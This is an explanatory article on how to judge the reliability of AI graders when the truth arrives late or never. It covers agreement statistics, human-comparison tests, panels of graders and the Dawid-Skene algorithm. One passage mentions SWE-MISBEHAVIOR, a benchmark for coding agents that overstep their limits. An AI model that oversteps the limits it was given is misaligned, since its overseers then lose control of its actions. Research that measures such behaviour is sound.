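# Judging whether graders of AI output are reliable when the truth arrives late or never

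## What it means to grade AI output before the truth is known

AI systems now write forecasts, computer code, investment advice and research proposals, and someone has to judge that output before acting on it. A *grader* is any person, model or program that scores or approves an AI output. Many graders are large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind chatbots), which researchers call "LLM judges". A developer gives the model an output and grading instructions, and the model returns a score. Grading often happens before anyone can know whether the output was good, which makes it hard to tell a reliable grader from an unreliable one.

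Research proposals are a typical case. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, December 2026) presents a database that condenses 256,227 AI papers for AI agents to consult before they propose new research. The agents wrote proposals in 38 research domains, each with a problem, a suggested mechanism, a brief plan for testing it and the conditions under which it would fail. Two AI graders scored the proposals on qualities such as importance, novelty and soundness. Whether a suggested mechanism works depends on experiments that somebody still has to run.

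Human experts can score the same kind of proposal, but they haven't seen the experiments either. For *IdeaScientist* (2026), which describes a similar system, two experts scored 50 AI-written proposals. Their scores correlated at 0.56, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relation. The three best AI graders correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59, and *IdeaScientist* concludes that AI graders are a reasonable proxy for expert assessment. Comparing those figures with 0.56 slightly favors the AI graders, because averaging two experts' scores removes some of their individual noise. A third expert no better than the first two would have correlated with that average at about 0.63. More importantly, agreement with experts doesn't show that AI graders can identify research that works.

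*Ground truth* is the fact or outcome that would show whether a grade was right. For a proposal, it is the result of the experiment. Ground truth can be missing because it arrives late, costs too much to obtain for every item, or does not exist.

### Late, costly and absent truth

Forecasts are the clearest example of output that must be graded before the truth is known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) released 3,000 tests built on questions that resolve in 2028, more than three years after publication. Until then, anyone comparing AI forecasters on those questions has to use something other than the answers.

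Investment is harder to grade because the outcome is noisy as well as late. In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) studied the written reasons that AI agents give for their trades. A sound investment thesis can look wrong for two quarters and prove right over five years, while a careless trade can make money by luck. Experts who read the agents' reasons also have to judge them before the outcome is known. Chang and colleagues therefore treat a panel of experts as another measuring instrument that needs testing, rather than taking its labels as ground truth.

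Sometimes the wait ends without a clear answer. In *From Checker to Forecaster*, Manchuliantsau (2026) notes that an outcome may stay private or be "censored", meaning the record stops before the outcome appears. His small pilot looked back at 26 start-ups from 2012 to 2014. Even with that much hindsight, it excluded five from the success-or-failure analysis because their outcomes were mixed. In other fields, evaluators settle for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), a framework for AI systems that do research, gives the example of using a laboratory fitness score in place of a treatment's eventual benefit in a living body.

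The wait is shorter for code. Automated tests can score an AI agent's patch immediately, but the patch is of little use until a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, agrees to merge it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers review 296 patches by AI agents from 2024 and 2025, most of which had passed the tests. Its paper, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches. The maintainers are also an imperfect standard, since they accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written patches that METR mixed in, all of which the projects had actually merged.

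To save time, the maintainers in that study reviewed only half of the available human patches. This problem arises when someone could check any given item, but checking them all would take too much time or money. A unit test or a mathematical solver can check an answer quickly and at little cost. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) contrasts tasks that can be checked this way with open-ended ones, which have no reference solution and need slow, expensive expert grading.

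According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), reviewers turn down nine in ten requests for funding from UK Research and Innovation, a British public funder. Another funder, La Caixa, already uses language models to sort its applications. Two human experts take a quick look at the lowest-scoring ones, and if both also find a proposal weak, La Caixa rejects it without the usual three detailed reviews. This saves effort where it is least likely to matter. But it also means that the grader helps decide which proposals are ever tested, since those without funding usually aren't, and no one then finds out if rejecting them was a mistake.

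Some grades will never have a truth to be checked against. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of measuring how much a chatbot's output demeans social groups to show how many choices come before the first measurement. Someone has to pick the groups, define "demeaning", and translate that definition into things a reader can count, such as passages that liken a group to animals. People can check whether a grader counted those passages correctly, but no later event will settle whether the definition was right, because that is a dispute about values. Wallach and colleagues write that abstract concepts have no directly observable labels that everyone accepts.

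Other claims are factual but can't be checked. For example, a patient takes a drug and recovers, and an AI system concludes that the drug caused the recovery. Nobody can observe whether the same patient would have recovered without it.

### Reliability and validity

Researchers who study AI graders have borrowed two terms from educational testing, where specialists have long dealt with scores that have no answer key. *Reliability* is how consistently grades repeat when one grader scores the same item again or different graders score it. *Validity* is how well grades track what they are meant to measure. According to a text from the National Academies Press, reliability establishes that a test measures something consistently, and validity concerns what it measures.

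A grader can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong. For example, a grader that always prefers the first of two answers will return the same verdicts every time it sees the same pairs in the same order, so its reliability is perfect. But if the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, the grader is right half of the time, the same as random guessing.

Real AI graders come close to this. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 of them in *Reliability without Validity*. The most repeatable was Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But when the researchers showed it each pair of answers in both orders, it picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time, whereas a grader with no position bias would pick each position 50% of the time. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a group of AI graders scored 0.945 out of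 1 for keeping their verdict when an edit didn't affect quality, but only 0.319 for changing it when a small edit did.

Poor reliability is still a problem in itself, because a grader whose verdict on an item keeps changing must be wrong about that item at least some of the time. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, had three AI graders repeat the same judgments 100 times, changing only the random seed. Agreement among the three ranged from 0.167 to 1.00 across repetitions. These were older models, and newer ones are often steadier, but relying on a single run is still risky.

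Reliability is necessary for accuracy but not sufficient. It is much easier to measure than accuracy because it needs no ground truth, only a second run of the grader or a second grader. People may therefore be tempted to report a reliability figure as if it showed that the grades were correct.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a standard reliability coefficient can be mistaken for a property of the grader when it mostly reflects the answers being graded. The coefficient measures how consistently the points on a checklist separate strong answers from weak ones. Zhu built a set of short science answers, each with a ten-point checklist, so that the way each answer was constructed determined the correct verdict on every point. The coefficient was 0.5223 when the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the answers and 0.5231 for a hypothetical grader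 that never errs. In a simulation, Zhu then held the error rate fixed and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, and the coefficient moved from 0.01 to 0.68.

### The two error rates

When ground truth is available, the most useful summary of a pass-or-fail grader is a table comparing its verdicts with the truth. In this table, "positive" means the grader passed the output.

| | Output is good | Output is bad |
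|---|---|---|
| Grader passes it | True positive | False positive |
| Grader fails it | False negative | True negative |

The *true-positive rate* is the share of good outputs that the grader passes, or true positives divided by everything in the "good" column. The *false-positive rate* is the share of bad outputs that it passes, or false positives divided by everything in the "bad" column. A perfect grader has a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0%. A grader that passes everything has a rate of 100% on both, so it is useless. The *Assessment Glossary* from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) uses "false positive" in the same sense, for a candidate who meets the standard on the test but does not truly meet it.

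A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. In Zhu's experiment, the AI grader was wrong on 4.72% of verdicts. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all of its errors were lenient. Zhu also found that five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, which helps identify the lines to rewrite.

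The error rates alone are not enough to tell how far to trust a pass, because that also depends on how much of the work reaching the grader is bad. With Zhu's two rates, about 9% of passes will be mistakes if half of the items are bad, and about 48% will be if nine in ten are bad. METR's finding about code is also a share of passes, in this case the share of test-passing patches that maintainers would reject. Nobody can calculate the tests' false-positive rate from it without knowing how many bad patches the tests stopped.

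Every entry in this table depends on the column headings, which require knowing the truth. When the truth is unknown, evaluators commonly use a human grader's verdicts for the headings instead. The table then measures agreement between two graders, which needs careful interpretation.

### Agreement and chance

Suppose that a person and an AI grader each mark the same 100 outputs.

| | AI passes | AI fails | Total |
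|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Human fails | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

They agree on 88 of the 100. But both of them pass nearly everything, and two graders who do that will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts this expected agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

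Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each kept the same pass rate but handed out passes at random. Both would pass an output 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8% of the time, and both would fail it 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8% of the time, so chance agreement is 83.6%. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.27. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

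The low figure reflects a real weakness in the AI grader. Of the ten outputs the human failed, the AI grader failed three and passed seven. If the human was right, the AI grader's false-positive rate is 70%. A program that passed all 100 outputs without reading them would have agreed with the human 90% of the time, more often than the AI grader did, but its kappa would be 0.

Published results show similar drops from raw agreement to kappa. One study in the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) had a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance can explain only part of that gap, although they attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement at about one third, since the possible verdicts are "first answer",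 "second answer" and "tie", and 85% agreement would then give a kappa of about 0.78. Their agreement figure also leaves out every pair that the humans called a tie, which probably explains the rest of the gap.

Kappa has a known weakness when one verdict is very rare. Chance agreement then approaches 100%, so a few disagreements can lower kappa to zero or below. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their limits, the AI model Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two types that hardly ever occurred, even though raw agreement on those two was high.

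For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its lopsided test sets. It reports raw agreement along with PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement differently and do not drop in the same way. On the 100 outputs above, PABAK is 0.76 and AC1 is about 0.86. Both are far higher than the kappa of 0.27, but the AI grader still missed seven of the ten failures. If the purpose of grading is to catch rare bad outputs, reporting the share caught is more useful than arguing over which coefficient is fairest.

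*Krippendorff's alpha* suits panels of more than two graders, sets in which some graders skipped some items, and numerical scores. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the 100 outputs above, it is also 0.27. On a scale of one to five, a weighted version of kappa counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as milder than one between 1 and 5. A rank correlation is better when only the order matters, for instance when a funder will pay for the top ten proposals. If one grader always scores a point lower than another, the two never agree on a score but rank the proposals identically. NCME also distinguishes inter-rater agreement from consistency of rank order.

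The popular scales for judging how high these numbers should be are conventions. In 1977 Richard Landis and Gary Koch labelled a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", without offering evidence for the cut-offs. Equally accurate graders can also fall into different bands depending on how many labels they choose from. Two graders who are each right 85% of the time, and who err independently, will have a kappa of 0.49 if they choose between two equally common labels and 0.69 if they choose among ten.

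A threshold makes more sense as a decision rule for a particular purpose. Before any scoring, Chang and colleagues decided to publish a ranking if their graders' weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.4 or above, and to publish none if it was below 0.2. Their three AI graders averaged 0.72 overall, but only 0.20 on whether an investment rationale respected its constraints. Graders that pass the threshold agree enough for a result to be reported, but they may still be wrong.

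### Five ways to judge a grader

Researchers have proposed five main answers to the question of when to trust a grader whose verdicts nobody can yet check.

- Compare the grader with people, and trust it if it agrees with them about as well as they agree with one another.
- Have several graders score the same items, and use the pattern of agreement and disagreement to estimate how often each one errs.
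- Look for contradictions in the grader's verdicts, and insert errors on purpose to see whether it notices them.
- Reward graders under a scoring rule that makes an honest report their best strategy.
- Obtain the truth for a sample of items, whatever it costs, and use that sample to correct the grades on the rest.

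## First view: a grader that agrees with people can be trusted

When an output has no answer key, people's judgment is usually the standard. A company that wants to know which of two chatbot replies is more helpful asks people to compare them. People disagree with one another, so an AI grader can't be expected to match every human verdict. On this view, the grader can be trusted if it agrees with experts about as well as they agree among themselves. Replacing an expert with the grader should then change the results no more than hiring a different expert would, and it costs far less.

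The argument is strongest where human judgment determines the correct answer. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) write in *AltRA-Test* that human judgment defines the correct label in tasks such as judging the quality of a chatbot's response. If "helpful" means what people find helpful, a grader that agrees with people is measuring the right thing. The argument is weaker where people can get a fact wrong, such as whether a proof is valid.

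### MT-Bench and the 85% figure

Using AI graders in place of people largely goes back to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Experts compared pairs of chatbot answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, compared answers in the same way. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. GPT-4 also agreed more than 80% of the time with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public put a question to two anonymous chatbots and pick the better reply.

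The same paper documented serious faults in GPT-4's grading, despite its 85% average agreement with people. When the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. They therefore counted a win only if it preferred the same answer in both orders. They also had it grade answers to ten math questions, each in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. With a reference solution to compare against, it did so in three. In at least one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem on its own, but the wrong answers it was grading misled it.

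### A formal test for replacing a person

The MT-Bench comparison left open how close to human agreement a grader must come, and how many items it takes to be sure. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned the idea into a statistical test that requires at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one person at a time. Suppose experts A, B and C have each marked the same 100 outputs. To compare the AI grader with A, the researchers check which of the two agrees better with B and C on each output. Say the AI grader agrees better on 15 outputs, A on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the AI grader is at least as good as A on 80% of the outputs, and A is at least as good as the AI grader on 85%.

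Because people cost more, Calderon and colleagues allow the AI grader to fall short by a margin of 20 percentage points if the humans are experts, 15 if they are skilled annotators and 10 if they are crowd workers. The AI grader "wins" against A if a significance test shows that its shortfall is smaller than the margin. In this example the shortfall is five points, which is enough for a win under the 20-point margin but not under the 10-point one, since 100 outputs are too few to rule out a true shortfall of ten. The researchers repeat the comparison for B and C, correct for running several tests, and approve the AI grader if it wins against at least half of the people. A pass therefore shows only that the grader is not much worse than a typical annotator.

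Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On every dataset except MT-Bench, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68% of the items but did not win against any of the three experts. This is weak evidence against GPT-4o, because the sample had only 120 items with about two experts each, and disagreement among the humans makes the test harder to pass. The experts agreed with one another on only 66% of the items when "tie" was a possible verdict.

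The results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about color, but the models struggled with questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetric. A hospital that approved a grader on its average across all the questions would have missed this difference.

Omar and colleagues extended the test to datasets in which different people label different items. They replaced one human label per item with the AI grader's and checked whether agreement within the panel fell by more than a small margin. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, AI graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with the best prompt for each. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

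One of these datasets provides the best evidence that such a test can identify accurate graders. It consists of small photographs whose correct labels are known, and the human annotators were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the humans passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

But the result may not apply to tasks that people often get wrong, because the test rewards agreement with people. Calderon and colleagues prove that for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal grader under their test always predicts the majority vote. If the majority is wrong about an item, a grader that gives the right answer loses credit. The test is also not very informative when people barely agree. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, even a grader that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell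 below 0.1 on Krippendorff's alpha. They recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

Many researchers use a simpler comparison. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can find formulas that fit scientific data. An AI grader checked whether each formula met the scientific requirements of its problem and judged how much of a hidden law the agent had recovered. Another grader judged whether models could recite the published formulas from memory. For each of the three tasks, Huang and colleagues compared the AI grader's verdicts with the majority verdict of five experts on 135 items. The kappas, which measure agreement beyond chance, were 0.82, 0.84 and 0.77, all within the range of agreement between pairs of experts.

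This is good evidence that the graders applied the instructions much as the experts did. But the comparison is a little generous to the graders, because a majority of five experts is steadier than any single expert and so easier to agree with. Comparing each expert with the majority of the other four would be fairer, and the leave-one-out test does something close to this.

### Similar agreement, different accuracy

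If agreement with people is a good guide to accuracy, graders that agree equally well with people should be about equally accurate. Norman and colleagues collected the data to check this. Their 21 AI graders made about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. MT-Bench includes human preferences, JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct answers in areas such as mathematics and coding, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a better and a worse response.

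Norman and colleagues emphasize that raw agreement exceeded kappa for every grader, by 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench and by about 10 on average on RewardBench. Ties probably explain part of the MT-Bench gap. The paper's results for individual graders are a bigger problem for the first view.

| AI grader | Agreement with human votes (MT-Bench) | Agreement with correct answers (JudgeBench) |
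|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |

On MT-Bench, these four graders are within two points of one another. On JudgeBench, where guessing would be right about half the time, two are nearly always right and the other two are wrong on a third of the items. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench.

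One reason is that human votes are noisy. If two experts agree on only about 81% of the pairs, even an excellent grader can't agree with them much more often than that, so strong and middling graders get similar scores near that limit. The 21 graders' kappas spanned 13.5 points on MT-Bench and 60.4 on JudgeBench. The two benchmarks also measure different things, since people may prefer a clear, friendly answer that contains a mistake. Someone who validated Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench and then used it to check mathematics would have been badly misled. The study switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, so they might do better on JudgeBench without that restriction.

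Faults were also easier to see on harder items. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 7.7% of the MT-Bench pairs and 25.3% of the JudgeBench pairs. Repeating the test with the answers in the same order wouldn't have revealed this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash, like Qwen 3 8B, was highly repeatable on MT-Bench but still favored one position, which it chose about 62% of the time.

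### High agreement, few faults caught

An overall agreement figure is least informative when faults are rare. Tang and Qu (2026) studied this in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. A "minimal pair" is two sentences that differ in one point of grammar, with one intended to be acceptable and the other not. Researchers use such pairs to test language models, but first they need to check that native speakers judge the sentences as intended.

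About 20 people had judged each of 348 pairs of English sentences. On 19 of the pairs, at most half of the judges chose the intended sentence. Tang and Qu had three AI models make the same choices and compared the models with panels of one, three and five people drawn from the same judges. They scored both the models and the panels against the judges who were not on the panels.

| Validator | Agreement with the majority | Share of rejected pairs it caught | Share of its flags that were right |
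|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 16% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 9% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.0% | 20% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.7% | 17% | 21% |

All three AI models agreed with the majority more often than a panel of five people did, but each caught less than half as many of the rejected pairs as one person working alone. People accepted about 95% of the labels, so approving every pair without reading it would have scored about as well on agreement. Every AI validator approved a pair in which "James is pleasant to flee from" was labeled acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" unacceptable, though only half of the human judges agreed with those labels.

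The size of the gap is uncertain because it rests on 19 pairs. One person also raised many false alarms, as most people accepted five out of six of the flagged pairs. The best AI validator did slightly better than one person and worse than three on a score that combines faults caught and false alarms avoided, but the difference from three people was well within the margin of error. The gap was also much smaller in a larger set of Quebec French pairs, where the same three models caught 38% to 46% of the 112 rejected pairs and one person caught 50%.

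The AI validators' mistakes still affected what the benchmark measured. When Tang and Qu removed every pair that one of the AI validators had flagged, the average accuracy of ten language models rose by 5.6 percentage points. Removing the same number of pairs at random made no difference. The validator had tended to flag pairs that people accepted and language models got wrong, so removing them made the test easier. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so the filter did more harm to the scores than to comparisons between models.

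### What a grader could score without judging quality

A grader can also agree with human labels for the wrong reasons. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* introduces the term *validation power* for how well a set of labels can expose a grader that doesn't measure what it is supposed to. To estimate it, the researchers built simple predictors that use only surface features of the answers, such as length, and measured how many of the labels these predictors reproduced. When the predictors reproduce more of the labels, a grader's agreement with those labels is weaker evidence that the grader measures what it should.

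On five public label sets, the surface-only predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels when they saw both answers in a pair. They reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. An AI grader that agrees with those votes 85% of the time is 35 points ahead of a coin toss, but only about 18 points ahead of a predictor that can't tell whether an answer is true.

Agreement with these votes can't be used to tell a grader that assesses quality from one that partly relies on features that tend to accompany it. The second kind would fail on a long, well-formatted answer that is wrong. The link between length and votes doesn't show that the voters were superficial, since longer answers may often be better, in which case length would predict a careful person's votes too. It also doesn't show that AI graders rely on length.

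The way a dataset is made often makes its labels predictable. Suppose a developer labels every answer from a strong model "good" and every answer from a weak model "bad". If the strong model also writes longer answers, a grader can score well by recognizing length. This problem is hard to fix. RewardBench tried to control for length by making sure the better response was no longer than the worse one. As a result, picking the shorter response gives the right answer on 59.7% of the pairs.

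### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers often have a model write several replies to the same prompt, use a grader to score each one and show the user the reply with the highest score. Landesberg (2026) found in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* that a grader with a respectable overall correlation can be poor at picking the best reply. GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores that Landesberg treated as the standard.

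To measure how useful the scores were for choosing, Landesberg calculated *recovery*:

recovery = (quality of the grader's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best picks − quality of random picks)

Recovery is 0% for a grader that does no better than chance and 100% for one that always finds the best reply. GPT-5's recovery was 21%. If a prompt's four replies have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick averages 0.74 and the best pick is worth 0.90. A grader with 21% recovery would average only about 0.78. GPT-5 found the best reply 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

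The overall correlation was higher mostly because prompts differ. Some prompts get good replies from every model and others get bad ones. A grader that scores the first group high and the second group low will have a higher correlation across the whole dataset, but this doesn't help it choose between four replies to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. With those shares, a grader that got the average quality of the replies to each prompt exactly right, but ranked the replies within each prompt at random, would have an overall correlation of √(0.74 × 0.81), or about 0.77, and a recovery of zero. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, GPT-5's correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.27.

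Ties made things worse, because the choice between replies that tie for the top score is random. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two replies to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time.

When the grader compared two replies directly instead of scoring each one separately, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs. The gain is partly specific to that test, because choosing between two replies is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad reply. Landesberg found less consistent gains in stricter tests with four replies. Still, GPT-5 often picked the better reply even when its separate scores for the two were identical.

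Landesberg notes that an overall correlation may be adequate for ranking whole models rather than individual replies. Averaging scores over thousands of prompts can show which model is better even when the grader is unreliable on any single prompt.

### Measuring agreement for the decision at hand

A defender of the first view can reply that these are faults in how people report agreement. Human labels exposed most of them, so the remedy is to use the labels better. A validation report should give agreement separately for good and bad outputs, because many easy passes can raise overall agreement even when a grader misses faults. It should also include hard items, where graders differ most, and show how well the grades support the decision they will inform. For a grader that picks the best reply, Landesberg recommends reporting recovery, the share of ties and the correlation within prompts.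 Norman and colleagues recommend testing on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers, and checking every pair in both orders.

Sometimes researchers use grades to reach a finding rather than to choose between outputs. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) used AI models to label 1.25 million comments on news articles as toxic or not, then measured whether toxicity rises deeper in a reply thread. With crowd workers' labels, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points per level, but with Claude Haiku 5.5's labels it rises by 0.93 points.

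The cause was the word "you". Claude Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain it and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. People deep in a thread are usually addressing someone, so Claude Haiku's false alarms became more frequent with depth and produced a trend that the human labels don't show.

Yue and Vance prove that errors spread evenly through a thread can only shrink a trend of this kind. Errors must vary with depth to create or reverse one, and an overall kappa doesn't show whether they do. In this dataset, a labeler with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged as many comments as the crowd could produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. In one comparison on a smaller sample, Claude Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma model did (a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26),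 but only Gemma got the direction of the trend right. To know whether to trust Claude Haiku's trend, a researcher would have needed to compare its errors at different depths.

Reporting agreement this way makes the first view much easier to defend, but people are still the standard, even on items that they get wrong or that have several reasonable ratings. It also costs more because people have to label more items. To estimate, within ten percentage points, the share of faulty items a grader catches, an evaluator needs up to about 100 faulty items. If faults are as rare as they were among the English sentence pairs, people would have to label roughly 1,800 randomly chosen items to find that many. A random sample of 100 items, which is often enough for the replacement tests, would contain five or six faulty ones.

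## Second view: several graders together can reveal who is right

A second approach uses no human labels. Several graders score the same items, and a statistical model estimates each grader's accuracy from the pattern of their agreements. Graders that are usually right will usually agree, because they give the same correct answers. A grader that often errs will stand out by disagreeing, provided that its errors don't coincide with the others'.

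### The jury theorem and panels of AI graders

The oldest argument for pooling verdicts is a theorem from 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it applies to groups, such as juries, that choose between two options by majority vote. If each member is right more than half of the time and the members err independently, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches 100%. For example, if each grader is right 80% of the time, the majority verdict is right about 90% of the time with three graders and 98% of the time with nine.

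The theorem requires *conditional independence*, which means that once the truth about an item is fixed, knowing whether one grader erred doesn't help predict whether another did. Good graders' verdicts will still be correlated, since they all tend to pass good outputs and fail bad ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that this requirement is in tension with the requirement that voters be competent. For example, people often become competent by studying the same evidence, and then any flaw in that evidence misleads all of them.

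Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) argued for panels of AI graders in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. At the time, most evaluators relied on a single large model such as GPT-4. Verga and colleagues combined three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, each model compared a chatbot's answer with a reference answer and marked it correct or incorrect, and the majority decided. The panel's agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. The panel also cost seven to eight times less to run. A panel can also limit the effect of one model's quirks. On a harder set of questions, the gap between the panel's scores and the human scores varied less from one chatbot to another than any single grader's did.

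But voting added little accuracy. The panel's kappa was at most 0.014 higher than its best member's, and on one question set it was slightly lower. On the first set, the members' kappas were 0.73 to 0.75, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 87% if correct and incorrect answers are equally common. If the errors of three such graders were independent, their majority vote would be right 95% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.90 instead of the panel's 0.76. Mistakes in the human labels may explain part of the shortfall, because they would make all three graders appear to err on the same items. Larger panels can have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that nine AI graders provided about as much information as two independent ones.

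### Finding three graders' accuracies without labels

If three graders make errors independently, how often they agree with each other is enough to work out how accurate each one is. A majority vote counts every grader equally and doesn't show which ones are good.

Suppose that every output is either good or bad and that each grader passes or fails it. To keep the mathematics simple, suppose also that each grader is equally accurate on good and bad outputs. Give a grader +1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong. Its average is then

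a = 2 × accuracy − 1

which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses.

Nobody can calculate this average directly, because that would require the truth. But there are only two possible verdicts, so two graders agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong. In either case, the product of their two numbers is +1, and when they disagree it is −1. The average of the product for graders 1 and 2 is therefore

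E12 = 2 × (share of outputs on which they agree) − 1

which anyone can calculate from the verdicts. If the graders err independently, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

E12 = a1 × a2

E13 = a1 × a3

E23 = a2 × a3

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only grader 1:

a1² = E12 × E13 / E23

Suppose graders 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the outputs, graders 1 and 3 on 66%, and graders 2 and 3 on 62%. Then E12 is 0.48, E13 is 0.32 and E23 is 0.24. This gives a1² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so a1 is 0.8 and grader 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives accuracies of 80% for grader 2 and 70% for grader 3.

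The square root also has a negative solution, in which the three graders are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. These accuracies produce the same rates of agreement, so the method relies on the assumption that the graders are mostly better than chance. It also needs many outputs, because the standard error of the estimate of grader 1's accuracy is about eight percentage points with 100 outputs and about two and a half with 1,000.

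### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

Real graders are often more accurate on good outputs than on bad ones, or the reverse. The lenient AI grader in Zhu's experiment, for example, was more accurate on good outputs. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an algorithm that can estimate each grader's error rates on good and bad outputs separately. They developed it to deal with errors in patients' medical records.

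With three graders, there are seven unknowns: a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate for each grader, and the share of outputs that are good. Three pass-or-fail graders can produce eight patterns of votes. The frequencies of those patterns must add up to 100%, so they supply seven independent numbers, which is just enough. The algorithm finds the unknowns that best explain the observed frequencies:

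1. Make a first guess at how likely each output is to be good, such as the share of graders that passed it.
2. Use these probabilities as provisional labels to estimate the share of good outputs and each grader's two rates. An output with a two-thirds chance of being good counts as two-thirds of a good output and one-third of a bad one.
3. Use the new rates to recalculate how likely each output is to be good, giving more weight to the votes of more accurate graders.
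4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

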